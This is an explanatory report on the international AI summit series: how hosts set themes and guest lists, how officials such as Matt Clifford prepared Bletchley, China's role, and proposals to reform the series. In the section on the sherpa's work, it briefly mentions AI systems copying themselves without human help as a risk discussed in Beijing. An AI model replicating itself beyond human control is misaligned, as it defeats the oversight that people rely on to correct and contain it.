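# International AI summits and how governments use them to announce and coordinate AI policy

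## The AI summits and the forums around them

An AI summit is a meeting, usually about two days long, where political leaders and ministers discuss artificial intelligence with each other and with the companies that build it. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed, and Switzerland will hold the fifth in Geneva in June 2027. These meetings are known as the AI summit series, which has no founding treaty and no permanent organisation to run it. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) found that the series still relies on informal arrangements, agendas driven by each host and an ad hoc secretariat, and argues that this limits its long-term effect on policy.

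One government at a time sends the invitations, does the drafting and pays much of the cost. A Swiss federal release on the Berufsbildung Schweiz site puts the cost of the main Geneva event at about 6 million Swiss francs.

### What a summit can and cannot do

A summit can bring together people who rarely meet. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the governments of the United States and China as guests at Bletchley, along with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Tencent. The Indian government's magazine New India Samachar (2026) counted more than 20 heads of state and 60 ministers at the New Delhi summit.

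A summit can also set a deadline. At Seoul, in May 2024, sixteen developers of advanced AI models pledged to publish their plans for handling severe risks before the Paris summit the following February. According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, a civil society tracker found after the deadline that six firms had fully met their commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. The effect was real but modest, and the deadline probably wasn't the only cause, since several of the sixteen had already published safety policies in October 2023. No government could penalise the six that fell short, because the pledge was a voluntary commitment, meaning a public promise by a company that no law enforces.

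Summits also produce texts, and sometimes work that continues after the meeting. The countries at Bletchley backed a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim version appeared in time for the Seoul summit and the full version in time for Paris.

Summits cannot make law. Their texts are neither statutes nor treaties, so a government that endorsed one and then did nothing would break no rule. In the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), governments "resolve" to cooperate, "encourage" developers to be open about their plans, and accept that national approaches "may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". The New Delhi text, on the site of India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), goes further, using the word "voluntary" ten times in a fairly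 short document.

### The diplomatic terms

Six terms recur in everything that follows, and Bletchley supplies an example of nearly all of them.

The host is the government that organises a summit, invites the guests and drafts the agenda. On 4 September 2023, two months before the Bletchley summit, Britain published five objectives for it as host. Two governments sometimes share part of the job, as South Korea and Britain did for the Seoul summit and France and India did for the Paris summit.

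A sherpa is the personal representative of a head of government who prepares a summit and negotiates its texts. The nearest equivalent for the Geneva summit is Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, whom the Swiss government has appointed as its "Delegate". The match is loose, because the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) makes her responsible for the summit's strategy, its high-level contacts and the search for possible outcomes, but does not mention negotiating texts.

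A deliverable is an announcement that officials prepare in advance so that a leader or minister has something to present. At Bletchley, Britain announced an £80 million programme to support AI work in Africa, together with Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and other partners. A joint commitment of that size takes longer than two days to negotiate, so the funders must have agreed it before the summit.

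A declaration is a non-binding text that governments endorse at a summit. Officials do most of the writing beforehand. Countries agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, for example, on the first of that summit's two days. The evidence is clearer for the Paris summit. The Council of the EU (2025) sent the summit statement to national delegations on 7 February, with "XX countries" where the number would go. The final text, the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), is dated 11 February and opens with participants "from over 100 countries". A New Delhi draft on the Council's website ends with a list of endorsing countries that reads "A, B and C".

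A chair's statement is a summary that the host issues in its own name, and other governments need not endorse it. The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that multiple participants thought voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal or regulatory footing. It also records a suggestion that, in some circumstances, developers should have to prove a model safe before deploying it. Neither idea is in the declaration. Britain could include them in the summary because it was only reporting what participants had said, which did not require 27 other countries to agree with the ideas.

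A readout is a government's own published account of a meeting. The British government's readout of the two-day Bletchley summit is in the records of the UK Parliament, and parts of it repeat the chair's summary almost word for word. Readers who want the Chinese or Kenyan view of the summit need a readout from that country's government.

### The summits so far

| Summit | Date | Host | Official name | Rough attendance | Main text |
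|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | AI Safety Summit | About 150 representatives | Bletchley Declaration (28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024) |
| Seoul | 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | AI Seoul Summit | Between 20 and 30 governments, depending on the official document | Seoul Declaration (10 countries and the EU) |
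| Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | AI Action Summit | More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet (58 countries by the French count) |
| New Delhi | 16–21 February 2026 | India | India AI Impact Summit 2026 | About 600,000 visitors; delegations from over 100 countries | New Delhi Declaration (90 countries, the EU and one UN agency) |
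| Geneva | 21–22 June 2027 | Switzerland | Geneva AI Summit 2027 | Still to come | Still to come |

The figures in the attendance column are not directly comparable. Britain's own count for its summit is 150 representatives, while *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives a cap of 100 people. CSIS is also the source of the figure of more than 1,000 for Paris. India's 600,000, written as "6 lakh" in Digital India's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), covers everyone who attended in person over six days, and the event included a large public expo. The 20-odd heads of state and 60 ministers are a better guide to its size as a diplomatic meeting.

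Seoul is the least tidy case, with a mixed format and sources that differ on attendance. When the British government handed over at Bletchley, it spoke of a "mini virtual summit" within six months. Leaders did meet online on the first day, but digital ministers met in person on the second, as planned in the UK Government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The programme in the UK Government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) gives 30 countries for the ministers' session, while the participants list under the same title, from the UK Government (2024), names 20 governments. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), which reproduces all the texts, 10 countries and the EU backed the leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the EU backed a separate ministers' statement. China is on the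 participants list but in neither text. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* reports that China was invited only to the ministers' meeting, which explains its absence from the leaders' declaration but not from the ministers' statement.

Signature counts also change over time, usually upwards. On the day the New Delhi summit closed, Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported 86 countries and two international organisations. The Indian ministry now lists 90 countries and two organisations, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. The Paris counts seem to differ because of the counting method. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Paris Summit launches platform to address digital divides* reported the French presidency's figure of 58 countries, whereas CSIS counted 61 countries and regional blocs together.

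The summits' official names went from "Safety" to "Action" to "Impact" as successive hosts changed the theme. The New Delhi summit was the first held in the Global South (Nolan, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). The United Arab Emirates is expected to host the 2028 summit, after Geneva, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

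### The other forums

Governments were already discussing AI in several other places when Britain sent out its invitations. At Seoul the leaders promised to work with initiatives at the United Nations, the G7, the G20 and the OECD, among others. These differ a good deal in who belongs and in what they can do:

- The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the EU taking part, and it can issue only non-binding texts, such as the code of conduct for AI developers that it published under Japan's presidency in 2023.
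- The G20 adds large emerging economies, including China, India and Brazil, as well as the EU and the African Union, and its leaders likewise agree texts that bind nobody.
- The OECD is a treaty organisation of nearly forty mostly wealthy countries with a permanent staff in Paris, and it can adopt decisions that bind its members, although its AI principles of 2019 are only a recommendation.
- The United Nations has 193 member states, whose General Assembly can make recommendations on AI but cannot legislate, while its Security Council can bind all members on matters of peace and security.
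- China's World AI Conference is an annual conference and trade fair in Shanghai that has no member states and no power to bind anyone, and the Chinese government uses it to put forward its own proposals on AI.

When the summit series was starting, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, was negotiating the first intergovernmental treaty on AI, which binds the states that ratify it. Britain and other countries at Bletchley welcomed that work but did not attempt a similar treaty themselves.

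One argument for adding the summits to the existing forums is that no other forum was dedicated to frontier AI, the most capable AI systems. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) made this argument in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made much the same point in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, describing Bletchley's focus on extreme risks as a complement to the wider work at the UN, the OECD and the G20. The argument fits Bletchley best and Seoul fairly well. It fits Paris and New Delhi less well, since both hosts widened the subject, and the UN has meanwhile started its own meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The first one brought several thousand people from more than 170 countries to Geneva in July 2026, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

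### Changing policy or presenting it

People who have worked on the summits tend to think they matter. In a 2025 memo, Velasco and colleagues credit the first two with moving both governments and companies to act. They list among the early achievements the national AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States, which are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Their verdict should be discounted somewhat, because the memo drew on a workshop with representatives of the summits' organisers and appeared a month before Paris, where the United States and Britain declined to sign the statement. The Swiss member of parliament Andrey (2026), in *Parldigi direkt*, was blunter about international summits in general, saying that some end with a group photo and few change the course of events.

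The record of the Bletchley summit can support either the view that AI summits change national policy or the view that governments use them to present policy they have already decided. The chair's summary notes that participants described their own national frameworks, among them a new American executive order on AI, which is a president's directive to federal agencies and needs no vote in Congress. President Biden had issued that order two days before the summit opened, so the discussions at Bletchley cannot have shaped it. But the summit's date had been public for weeks, and a known date can make officials finish something that would otherwise have waited, or make a leader want something to show. To settle the question, one would need to know more than the order of events: what a government would have done without the summit, when it would have done it, and whether the summit changed the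 policy's content or only the date of its announcement.

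## How the host chooses the subject and the guests

The host of an AI summit decides what the meeting is about, whom to invite and which guests will sit in which room. No treaty limits these choices. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, prepared the Bletchley summit as one of two representatives of the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Six days after it closed, he gave evidence to Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. When an MP asked whether later summits would also be about safety, he answered, "It will be for the hosts." The transcript, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), is a rare insider's account of how a host made its choices.

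### The name and the theme

Britain chose "safety" partly because of timing. Clifford said that in the summer of 2023 the government expected AI companies to release models in 2024 that had cost 10 to 100 times as much to train as GPT-4, the model then behind the paid version of ChatGPT. Neither the companies nor governments could predict what those models would be able to do. The organisers used "safety" to cover both who could get hold of dangerous capabilities and whether AI systems did what their users intended.

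Britain also had a diplomatic reason: it wanted to put AI safety at the centre of the international agenda, which the existing forums had not done. Clifford told MPs that, in the summer, his team would probably have been happy with that as the main outcome. Choosing the subject was therefore a large part of what Britain wanted to achieve, whatever the guests agreed.

South Korea and France dropped "safety" from the names of their summits, although Clifford said that both had accepted "on the basis of it being the AI safety summit". South Korea called its meeting the AI Seoul Summit, and France chose "AI Action Summit". Seoul stayed fairly close to the original subject, adding the benefits of advanced AI to its risks. France broadened the subject further. Its summit had several tracks (strands of work that a host sets up under the main theme), including one on the future of work and another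 on innovation and culture, according to Velasco and colleagues. The final Paris statement was about "inclusive and sustainable" AI. This suggests that France wanted a summit about how people use AI and who benefits from it, with safety as one subject among several.

India's "AI Impact Summit" had seven themes, which the organisers called chakras, including science and human capital, according to Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026). Its Sanskrit slogan translates as "Welfare for all, Happiness for all". Research ICT Africa, a policy research institute, saw the Indian theme as a direct challenge to the narrow agendas of earlier summits, because it treated AI as a path to development and a way to reduce digital divides. Unlike Britain, India had a reason to change the subject, because few developing countries have companies that build frontier models but all of them could use AI.

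A host that adds subjects to a summit also has to add guests who know about them. Velasco and colleagues warned before the Paris summit that a wide scope could shift attention from the small group of companies developing advanced AI to a much larger group of technology companies, and could draw the summits into other disputes, such as how to govern social media. Yadav, Heyes and Sarma (2026), in *Countdown to the India AI Impact Summit 2026*, describe how attendance grew from 28 states at Bletchley to what they expected to be the largest gathering of its kind in New Delhi. Chatham House observed that by then safety and security had to compete for attention with promises to speed up AI and spread it more widely.

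### China's invitation to Bletchley

The hardest decision about the Bletchley guest list was whether to invite China, which belonged there on almost any view of the subject. The Financial Times reported that British officials had at first described the summit as a meeting of "like-minded countries", diplomats' term for allies and partners that share security ties. In September 2023 the government announced that it had also invited China. James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, argued that Britain could not protect its public from the risks of AI if it excluded one of the leading AI nations, according to LBC's *UK invites China to AI safety summit despite parliamentary spying row*. The announcement came at an awkward time, just after news broke that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for China, which he denied.

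The invitation to China left most of the details open. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, told the Financial Times that Britain was still "working through" what form China's participation would take. The Independent reported that Sunak's two representatives were discussing this with Beijing. His spokesman would not say whether the invitation was for President Xi Jinping, and left it to the Chinese government to decide whether to come and whom to send. Clifford later told MPs that he had done "a lot of work with the Chinese Government" in preparing the summit. He did not describe what Beijing asked for, but said that Britain had to keep the declaration "relatively high-level", apparently in part so that China could agree to it. Beijing eventually sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology.

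In the last week before the summit, Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor as prime minister, wrote to him asking him to reconsider inviting China. She argued that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control and that "no reasonable person" expected China to keep to anything agreed there, according to City AM's *‘No reasonable person’ can expect China to play by AI rules*. She also pointed out that Britain had decided in 2020 to remove equipment made by China's Huawei from its 5G networks. Sunak kept the invitation open. He held that a serious AI strategy had to include at least an attempt to engage all the leading AI powers, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023).

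Truss's objection was about compliance, so it has less force against a non-binding declaration. It is stronger where governments share secrets or rely on each other to carry out sensitive work, and Britain did exclude China from those activities.

### Two rooms on day two

On Thursday, the second day, Sunak met leaders of like-minded countries and AI companies. Britain did not list China among the participants and declined to explain why. Wu was also missing from the official group photograph, so reporters assumed China was absent. The next day, China's science ministry said Wu had attended a ministerial meeting at the summit on Thursday, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023).

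According to Clifford's evidence, two sessions ran on Thursday. Sunak chaired one on security cooperation and AI model testing, for like-minded countries only. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, chaired the other, to which Britain had invited ministers from all 28 countries. Its main result was the agreement to produce the scientific report under Yoshua Bengio. China "participated fully" in Donelan's session and supported the report.

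So the reports that China missed all of day two were wrong. The correction that followed was also slightly inaccurate. The Reuters headline put China in a "leaders'" meeting, and *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) placed Wu in closed-door meetings of "government leaders", but according to Clifford, China did not attend the leaders' session. Wu's presence that day is well established, because the Chinese ministry and the British organiser both confirmed it, for different reasons.

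Clifford also said that Britain had always intended to hold a session for like-minded countries and that the arrangement "was not a change of plan". The evidence for this is weaker because it comes only from him. He told the same committee that the organisers had planned a broad first day and "then realised" that there was enough material for ministers to continue on the second. Britain may have planned the meeting with allies first and added the larger ministerial session later, which gave China a place on both days. The early description of the summit as a meeting of like-minded countries is consistent with this but does not prove it.

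Clifford explained the separate rooms mostly in terms of jurisdiction. He said that Chinese AI companies did not serve customers abroad and Western ones did not serve customers in China. He added that the testing under discussion was "quite intrusive" and depended on governments with a long record of security cooperation. Aaron Bell, the Conservative MP questioning him, pointed out that the commercial separation might not last. Clifford accepted that common standards would be good, but thought it unlikely that China would ever join the same testing regime.

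Britain also made a second selection among the companies, inviting nine developers to day two. Seven had already made safety commitments to the White House. Britain added one of Elon Musk's companies and the French company Mistral, which it chose partly to give a voice to open-source AI, where developers release their models for anyone to use and modify. All nine backed the agreement on testing.

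Later hosts have had less trouble over China. South Korea limited China to the ministers' session, much as Britain had done. In New Delhi, another vice minister of science and technology, Chen Jiachang, led the Chinese delegation, according to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. Reports before the summit suggested that China wanted to observe and learn without dominating the discussion.

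### The civil society groups

Britain also faced complaints about guests it had not invited. After the summit, the law firm Taylor Wessing noted that civil society and campaign groups felt underrepresented. The complaint was partly about the summit's subject. In expert comments from the University of Oxford (2023), one contributor argued that people already knew the risks of existing AI systems and how to address them, and that governments should not use frontier AI as an excuse to avoid regulating those systems.

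Emran Mian, a senior official in the technology department, answered the complaint when he appeared beside Clifford. He said that reporters had exaggerated the split between civil society groups worried about present harms and companies worried about human extinction. He added that the government had published the list of civil society organisations that attended, and that they did not all take the same side. Officials had also held events and discussions with the Royal Society, the British Academy and the trade body techUK before the summit. Clifford gave an example from the summit itself, where the government's researchers had shown participants that an AI model gave less ambitious advice when given hints that the user was working class.

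The officials answered criticism of the summit's subject better than criticism of who could attend. The demonstration shows that the programme included bias, although Clifford accepted that the summit had concentrated on catastrophic risk. But meeting the Royal Society, the British Academy and techUK did little for campaigners who wanted to attend, because the first two are academies of scholars and techUK represents technology companies. Clifford also said that day two had one session for governments and companies and another for governments alone, so civil society could take part only on the first day.

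The dispute returned in a different form at New Delhi. Organisations from developing countries took part in a way they had not at earlier summits, according to Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026). But Chatham House reported concerns that India was sidelining civil society. The main day brought together technology executives and government representatives, while some other participants planned to attend fringe events. Brookings, the Washington think tank, asked future organisers to include civil society groups in designing the agenda rather than relegate them to "last-day slots in off-center rooms". India seems to have admitted far more people than Britain did while keeping its main sessions for much the same kinds of guest.

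Money is another barrier. In May 2026 the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, rights groups and academics, helped run an online workshop with Swiss officials and more than 65 participants from five regions. Participants most consistently asked for travel funding and help with visas. They also wanted a formal role in setting the agenda and an explanation afterwards of how the organisers had used their suggestions.

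### Choosing the next host

Finally, the host helps decide who will hold the next summit. No rule governs this choice, and governments have so far volunteered. By the end of the Bletchley summit, South Korea and France had agreed to hold the next two.

Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister whose department covers communications, attended the Bletchley and Paris summits and expressed Switzerland's interest in hosting while in Paris, according to a later account by the Federal Council, the country's government. In June 2025 the Council decided that the summit should take place in Geneva. By January 2026 it had finished preparing, working closely with India, and was ready to host, but it left the final decision to the New Delhi summit, according to its *AI Summit 2027* (2026). President Guy Parmelin announced in New Delhi that Switzerland would host, at a working session with Prime Minister Narendra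 Modi and other leaders.

The Swiss announcements mention no rival candidate and no vote. Switzerland apparently offered, India agreed and nobody objected.

Swissinfo (2026) reported that Parmelin said at the same session that the United Arab Emirates would host in 2028. Three months later, Swiss officials told the Global Network Initiative's workshop only that the Emirates and Japan had expressed interest in hosting future summits. The officials may have been cautious, or the arrangement for 2028 may have been less settled than Parmelin suggested. Japan could be a candidate for a later year.

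### A narrow summit or a broad one

Since each host can reopen the question of what the summit is for, the argument about scope comes back every time.

One argument for a narrow summit is that few organisations build the most capable AI. Clifford said in 2023 that the companies that could afford to build it were all in the United States, London or China, with a few in Europe hoping to join them. An agreement between those companies and the governments with power over them on how to test dangerous models would benefit the rest of the world, and signatures from a hundred other governments could not make up for the lack of one. Another argument is that a small group with one subject can discuss specifics. The testing agreement at Bletchley came out of a session with nine companies and roughly ten governments.

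Velasco and colleagues also draw a comparison with the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which countries phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. They attribute its success partly to a clearly defined scope. Chatham House made a similar argument before the results of the New Delhi summit were known, predicting that it would probably not produce a meaningful international agreement on governance because it was too crowded and had too many agendas. It recommended working out solutions in smaller settings, then using the large gatherings to spread them.

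Supporters of a broad summit focus on the people AI affects. Clifford acknowledged that two questions came up often at Bletchley: whether a few companies in a few countries should control the models if they are as powerful as their makers claim, and where that would leave the Global South. A summit limited to those companies and their governments would leave the answers to the people who gain most from the present arrangement. It would probably also neglect harms that are already happening. Participants in the Global Network Initiative's workshop named biometric surveillance, companies' use of communities' data without consent, and the energy and water that data centres consume. A government with no frontier developer of its own may be able to do more about these harms than about other parts of AI policy.

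The two sides disagree partly because they want different things from a summit. The narrow approach has the better record so far of getting powerful companies to promise something specific, since the clearest promises came from Bletchley and Seoul. But it relies on the few countries that matter being able to work together, and the most sensitive session at Bletchley left out China, one of those countries. The weakness of the broad approach is that countries can attend without having influence. Research ICT Africa welcomed the wider participation at New Delhi, but asked what the signatures of 88 countries would mean for AI governance led by the Global South.

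### The Oxford proposals

Velasco and colleagues tried to keep the advantages of both approaches in a January 2025 memo for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which proposed permanently dividing the summits into two tracks. Track 1 would deal with the governance of advanced AI, meaning systems at least as capable as the most powerful of the day, and would include a core group of leading AI countries and the leading AI companies. Track 2 would cover public-interest uses of AI and its wider effects on society, and would include a much larger group of countries.

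They also proposed a "troika" of the previous, current and next hosts, so that a new host would not have to start from nothing and someone would still be responsible for unfinished work after the host changed.

| Element | Proposal of January 2025 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Track 1 countries bid and vote, two years ahead, with rotation between regions where feasible | Hosts announced up to 2028, with no sign of a vote |
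| Secretariat | A small core team stays from one summit to the next and works with the host's own staff | Still ad hoc |
| Participants | Entry to Track 1 depends on published criteria; the host and a Track 1 committee bring in others for Track 2 | No permanent two-track system |
| Agenda | A Track 1 committee keeps a plan covering several years; the host sets the Track 2 agenda | Each host still sets its own |
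| Frequency | One summit a year, with technical and ministerial meetings in between | A year between Paris and New Delhi, then 16 months until Geneva |

Under the memo's proposal, hosts would keep the final say over their own summit's deliverables, a concession the middle column leaves out. The memo also called for regular contact with the UN and the network of national AI safety institutes.

Track 1 looks a lot like Sunak's session on day two at Bletchley, possibly because one of the main co-authors, Henry de Zoete, had led Britain's work on that summit. The important difference is in the suggested criteria for admitting a country, which include its AI capabilities, legal authority over leading developers, concentration of expert talent and regulation. China would qualify on those grounds, although it failed the test of being like-minded. Several of the authors work at Chinese institutions.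 The memo also recommends letting companies in, and another main co-author works at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would presumably gain a place in Track 1. The memo states that not every author agrees with every proposal.

The plan would give Track 1 a great deal of power. Its members would choose each host from among themselves, decide the agenda on advanced AI and help to choose the countries in Track 2. Most governments would be invited but have little influence, and critics of narrow summits already object to something similar. The government that pays for a summit currently chooses its subject, and it has little incentive to share that choice with a committee, as the plan would require.

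Opinions differed on how often to hold the summits. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *AIGI Spring Newsletter*, de Zoete argued after the Paris summit that they should take place every six months, because companies were releasing new models every quarter and a year was too long to wait. The Bletchley and Seoul summits were six months apart, and no summit since has followed the previous one that quickly.

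In their July 2026 update, Velasco and colleagues reported two improvements, wider participation and the announcement of hosts through 2028. The announcement is progress on planning because it would give the Emirates about the two years' notice that the memo recommended. They found that little else had changed, and again called for two tracks, a more durable secretariat, a coordinated agenda and technical meetings alongside the summits. Governments have adopted the part of the plan that restricts hosts least. An informal version of a troika may also be emerging, since Switzerland prepared its candidacy with India and Parmelin spoke of working with the Emirates.

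### Geneva 2027

Switzerland, for example, has chosen the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust" for its planned summit and set two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all, and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. The second priority brings back the word "safe", though safety is not the main theme.

Switzerland's stated aims for the summit have shifted. In June 2025 the Federal Council said that a summit could highlight the importance of international law and fundamental rights. That November, Switzerland Global Enterprise's *Switzerland plans AI summit in Geneva in 2027* (2025) described a wish to present the country as a hub for research and innovation, with human rights as one focus. In September 2026 Rösti told a forum in Bern that the summit should show that Switzerland offers the best conditions for investing in AI projects. According to Netzwoche's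 *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026), he described this as the summit's most important goal. He explained that "innovation" in the motto was mainly for Swiss business and research, and "trust" was for governments.

Rösti's emphasis may reflect his audience, since the motto has two halves and he can stress whichever suits the occasion. He was speaking at an event organised by Digitalswitzerland, which promotes the country's digital economy. Two months earlier, at the UN's dialogue on AI governance, he had stressed human rights and the participation of developing countries, as La Télé reported.

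Money limits what Switzerland can do. Rösti has acknowledged that the budget for the main event, about 6 million francs, is small. In 2025 the Federal Council assumed that existing funds, third-party contributions and sponsorship would cover the summit at no additional cost to the federal government. A host that relies on sponsors has to worry about what they expect in return, especially when AI companies are likely to be both sponsors and guests. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) therefore includes a rule that financial contributions will not influence the summit's strategic direction, official agenda or political outcomes. The Council announced the rule without explaining how it would enforce it, for example by publishing the sponsors' names or capping their contributions.

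A modest budget may suit the role some Swiss advisers have in mind. Contributors to a consultation in spring 2026 broadly agreed that Switzerland's advantage did not lie in scale, according to ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap GenAI Zurich Checkpoint Report* (2026). They wanted a summit that drew on the country's reputation as a trusted place to meet and produced practical tools that would remain useful afterwards. Swiss officials have told civil society groups that they want continuity with earlier summits and hope to avoid duplicating the UN's work. Partnership on AI, an organisation that brings together companies and civil society, plans to help with continuity by tracking what has become of the commitments from all the earlier summits, according to its *Building Momentum*.

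Switzerland has been fairly open about preparing the summit. Under the name "Road to Geneva", it is encouraging meetings and consultations for governments, businesses, researchers and civil society, which their organisers can announce on the summit's website. But the Federal Council had already set the motto and priorities by August 2026, so these consultations can more easily add detail to the agenda than change it. Neither of the two Swiss priorities mentions human rights, the priority that came up first in every region at the May workshop, although "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" could include them. The August announcement also did not mention travel funding or help with visas.

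## The officials who prepare and negotiate a summit

After a head of government announces a summit, other people spend months preparing it. Britain's preparations for Bletchley are the easiest to follow, mainly because Matt Clifford has described them at length twice, to MPs in November 2023 and to the podcaster Jordan Schneider in March 2024 (*Matt Clifford*).

### Who did what at Bletchley

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pledged in June 2023 to hold the summit, and he took the decisions that carried political risk. One was to invite China, which no temporary adviser could have decided. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, called the invitation "a very big call" by the prime minister, who presumably had to get American consent for it. Sunak's rank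 also helped to attract senior guests. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, Matthew Gill credited him with securing the American vice president, the president of the European Commission and the heads of several AI companies, but noted that key delegates confirmed very late.

Sunak gave the preparation to two personal representatives, Clifford and Jonathan Black. The UK government's *Experts to lead AI Safety Summit preparations as new funding announced*, published on 10 August, gave them the joint task of rallying "leading AI nations, companies and experts" and making sure the summit led to a shared approach to AI's risks. It did not divide the work between them. Clifford ran Entrepreneur First, an investment firm he had co-founded, and chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on research. Black had been Britain's sherpa for the G7 and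 G20 and a deputy national security adviser. Clifford later told MPs that he and Black were "hauled in from outside", which was only partly true of Black, a civil servant on leave for a fellowship at Oxford.

Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, was the responsible minister. She chaired the ministers' session on day two and met separately with Wu Zhaohui, the Chinese vice minister. Unlike a sherpa on a short appointment, she also had to defend the results in Parliament afterwards.

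Her department supplied the civil servants. Emran Mian, the director general who gave evidence alongside Clifford, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the same officials set up the summit and worked on the G7's AI process. That must have made it easier to keep the two sets of texts consistent. Researchers from the government's AI taskforce opened each roundtable with early findings, many not yet peer reviewed. For the scientific report under Yoshua Bengio, Clifford expected a small secretariat to "physically type the report" while the experts decided its content.

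Henry de Zoete advised Sunak on AI at 10 Downing Street. The UK government's *Henry De Zoete* credits him with leading the national AI strategy, including the summit and the creation of the AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute). His role overlapped with the mandate of Clifford and Black, and the job titles do not show who decided what. Most likely, the two representatives dealt with foreign governments and companies, while de Zoete kept the summit consistent with the prime minister's other plans for AI, especially the new institute.

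### The sherpa's work, step by step

Very little was decided when Clifford and Black started. *UK "Global AI Summit" Update* (2023), a note from the law firm Akin Gump on the day of the announcement, listed the open questions: the date, the guest list, the main deliverable, the role of civil society and who in the government was in charge. Clifford and Black had to help settle the summit's purpose before they could negotiate anything, and Britain published its objectives for the summit less than four weeks later.

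A sherpa then has to find out what each government wants and what it will refuse. Clifford said his team was in touch with the White House and the US Department of Commerce weekly at first and daily towards the end. The team also spent a lot of time with the European Commission, and some of the team went to Beijing to meet officials, companies and academics. At the Beijing Academy of AI, a research institute, Clifford found that his hosts sorted the risks into much the same categories as Western researchers. One risk they talked about was AI systems that copy themselves without human help.

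These conversations helped Britain judge how ambitious to be. Clifford told Schneider that Bletchley had a global layer, which he had always expected to be "thin", and a "thick" layer among Western governments, which produced the agreement on testing models.

Officials then argue over wording. Clifford refused to tell MPs what individual governments had said, but he named some of the difficult subjects. Even the definition of frontier AI was contentious when the process began. Open-source models were also contentious, because supporters argue that openness lets outsiders inspect powerful systems and keeps a few American companies from controlling them, whereas opponents argue that nobody can take back a dangerous model once its developer has released it. Participants also disagreed widely about whether bias and unequal economic effects count as safety issues. A sherpa with ten weeks cannot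 resolve these disputes and has to look for wording that leaves them open but still has some substance.

Officials had to negotiate separately with the companies. Three leading developers had promised earlier in the summer to give the British taskforce access to their models. Turning these promises into formal agreements was "hugely complex", according to Clifford, because the documents had to protect trade secrets and sensitive security information. Britain asked to test the models in the form that the public would use. It did not ask for the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Handing those over would have amounted to handing over the model itself. Britain also obtained "logging-free access", under which the companies would not use the government's test questions in future versions of their models.

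A sherpa also has to arrange what happens after the summit. The clearest example from Bletchley is the decision to hold the next summit after six months instead of twelve, which Clifford called "a bit of a coup". When the MP Aaron Bell asked whether the scientific report would be out of date as soon as it appeared, Clifford said this worry had prompted the push for an earlier summit. The organisers wanted Bengio as chair partly because he was willing to finish something in time, and they doubted that the UN's new advisory body on AI could work as fast.

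Clifford said all this took ten weeks, followed by a two-week handover. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2025) lists him in the post from 1 August to 2 November, about thirteen weeks, but he told MPs on 8 November that his last day would be that Friday. He seems to have counted the ten weeks from his arrival in the department at the end of August.

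### An investor and a diplomat

The government said in its announcement that hardly anyone from the private sector had held a diplomatic post of this kind. There was a reasonable case for trying it, since the companies at Bletchley knew more than any government about the models they were about to release and were parties to the summit's most specific agreement. Someone who knew the industry had a better chance of telling a real concession from a token one. Clifford was also easy to work with, according to some of the people quoted in Nicole Kobie's *Who is Matt Clifford?*, who described him as "warm and personable" and good with politicians.

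Clifford told Schneider that he arrived with a "relatively narrow view" of what Britain wanted in AI and what it could trade for it. But the companies and countries involved were also discussing other issues with the British government. While he prepared the summit, the Online Safety Bill was going through Parliament, and several large technology companies disliked it. A company that is fighting one of a government's bills may be less willing to help that government with model testing. An official with years in government would probably have anticipated this. Clifford thought that a crash course in how governments, particularly foreign ones, make decisions would have helped him.

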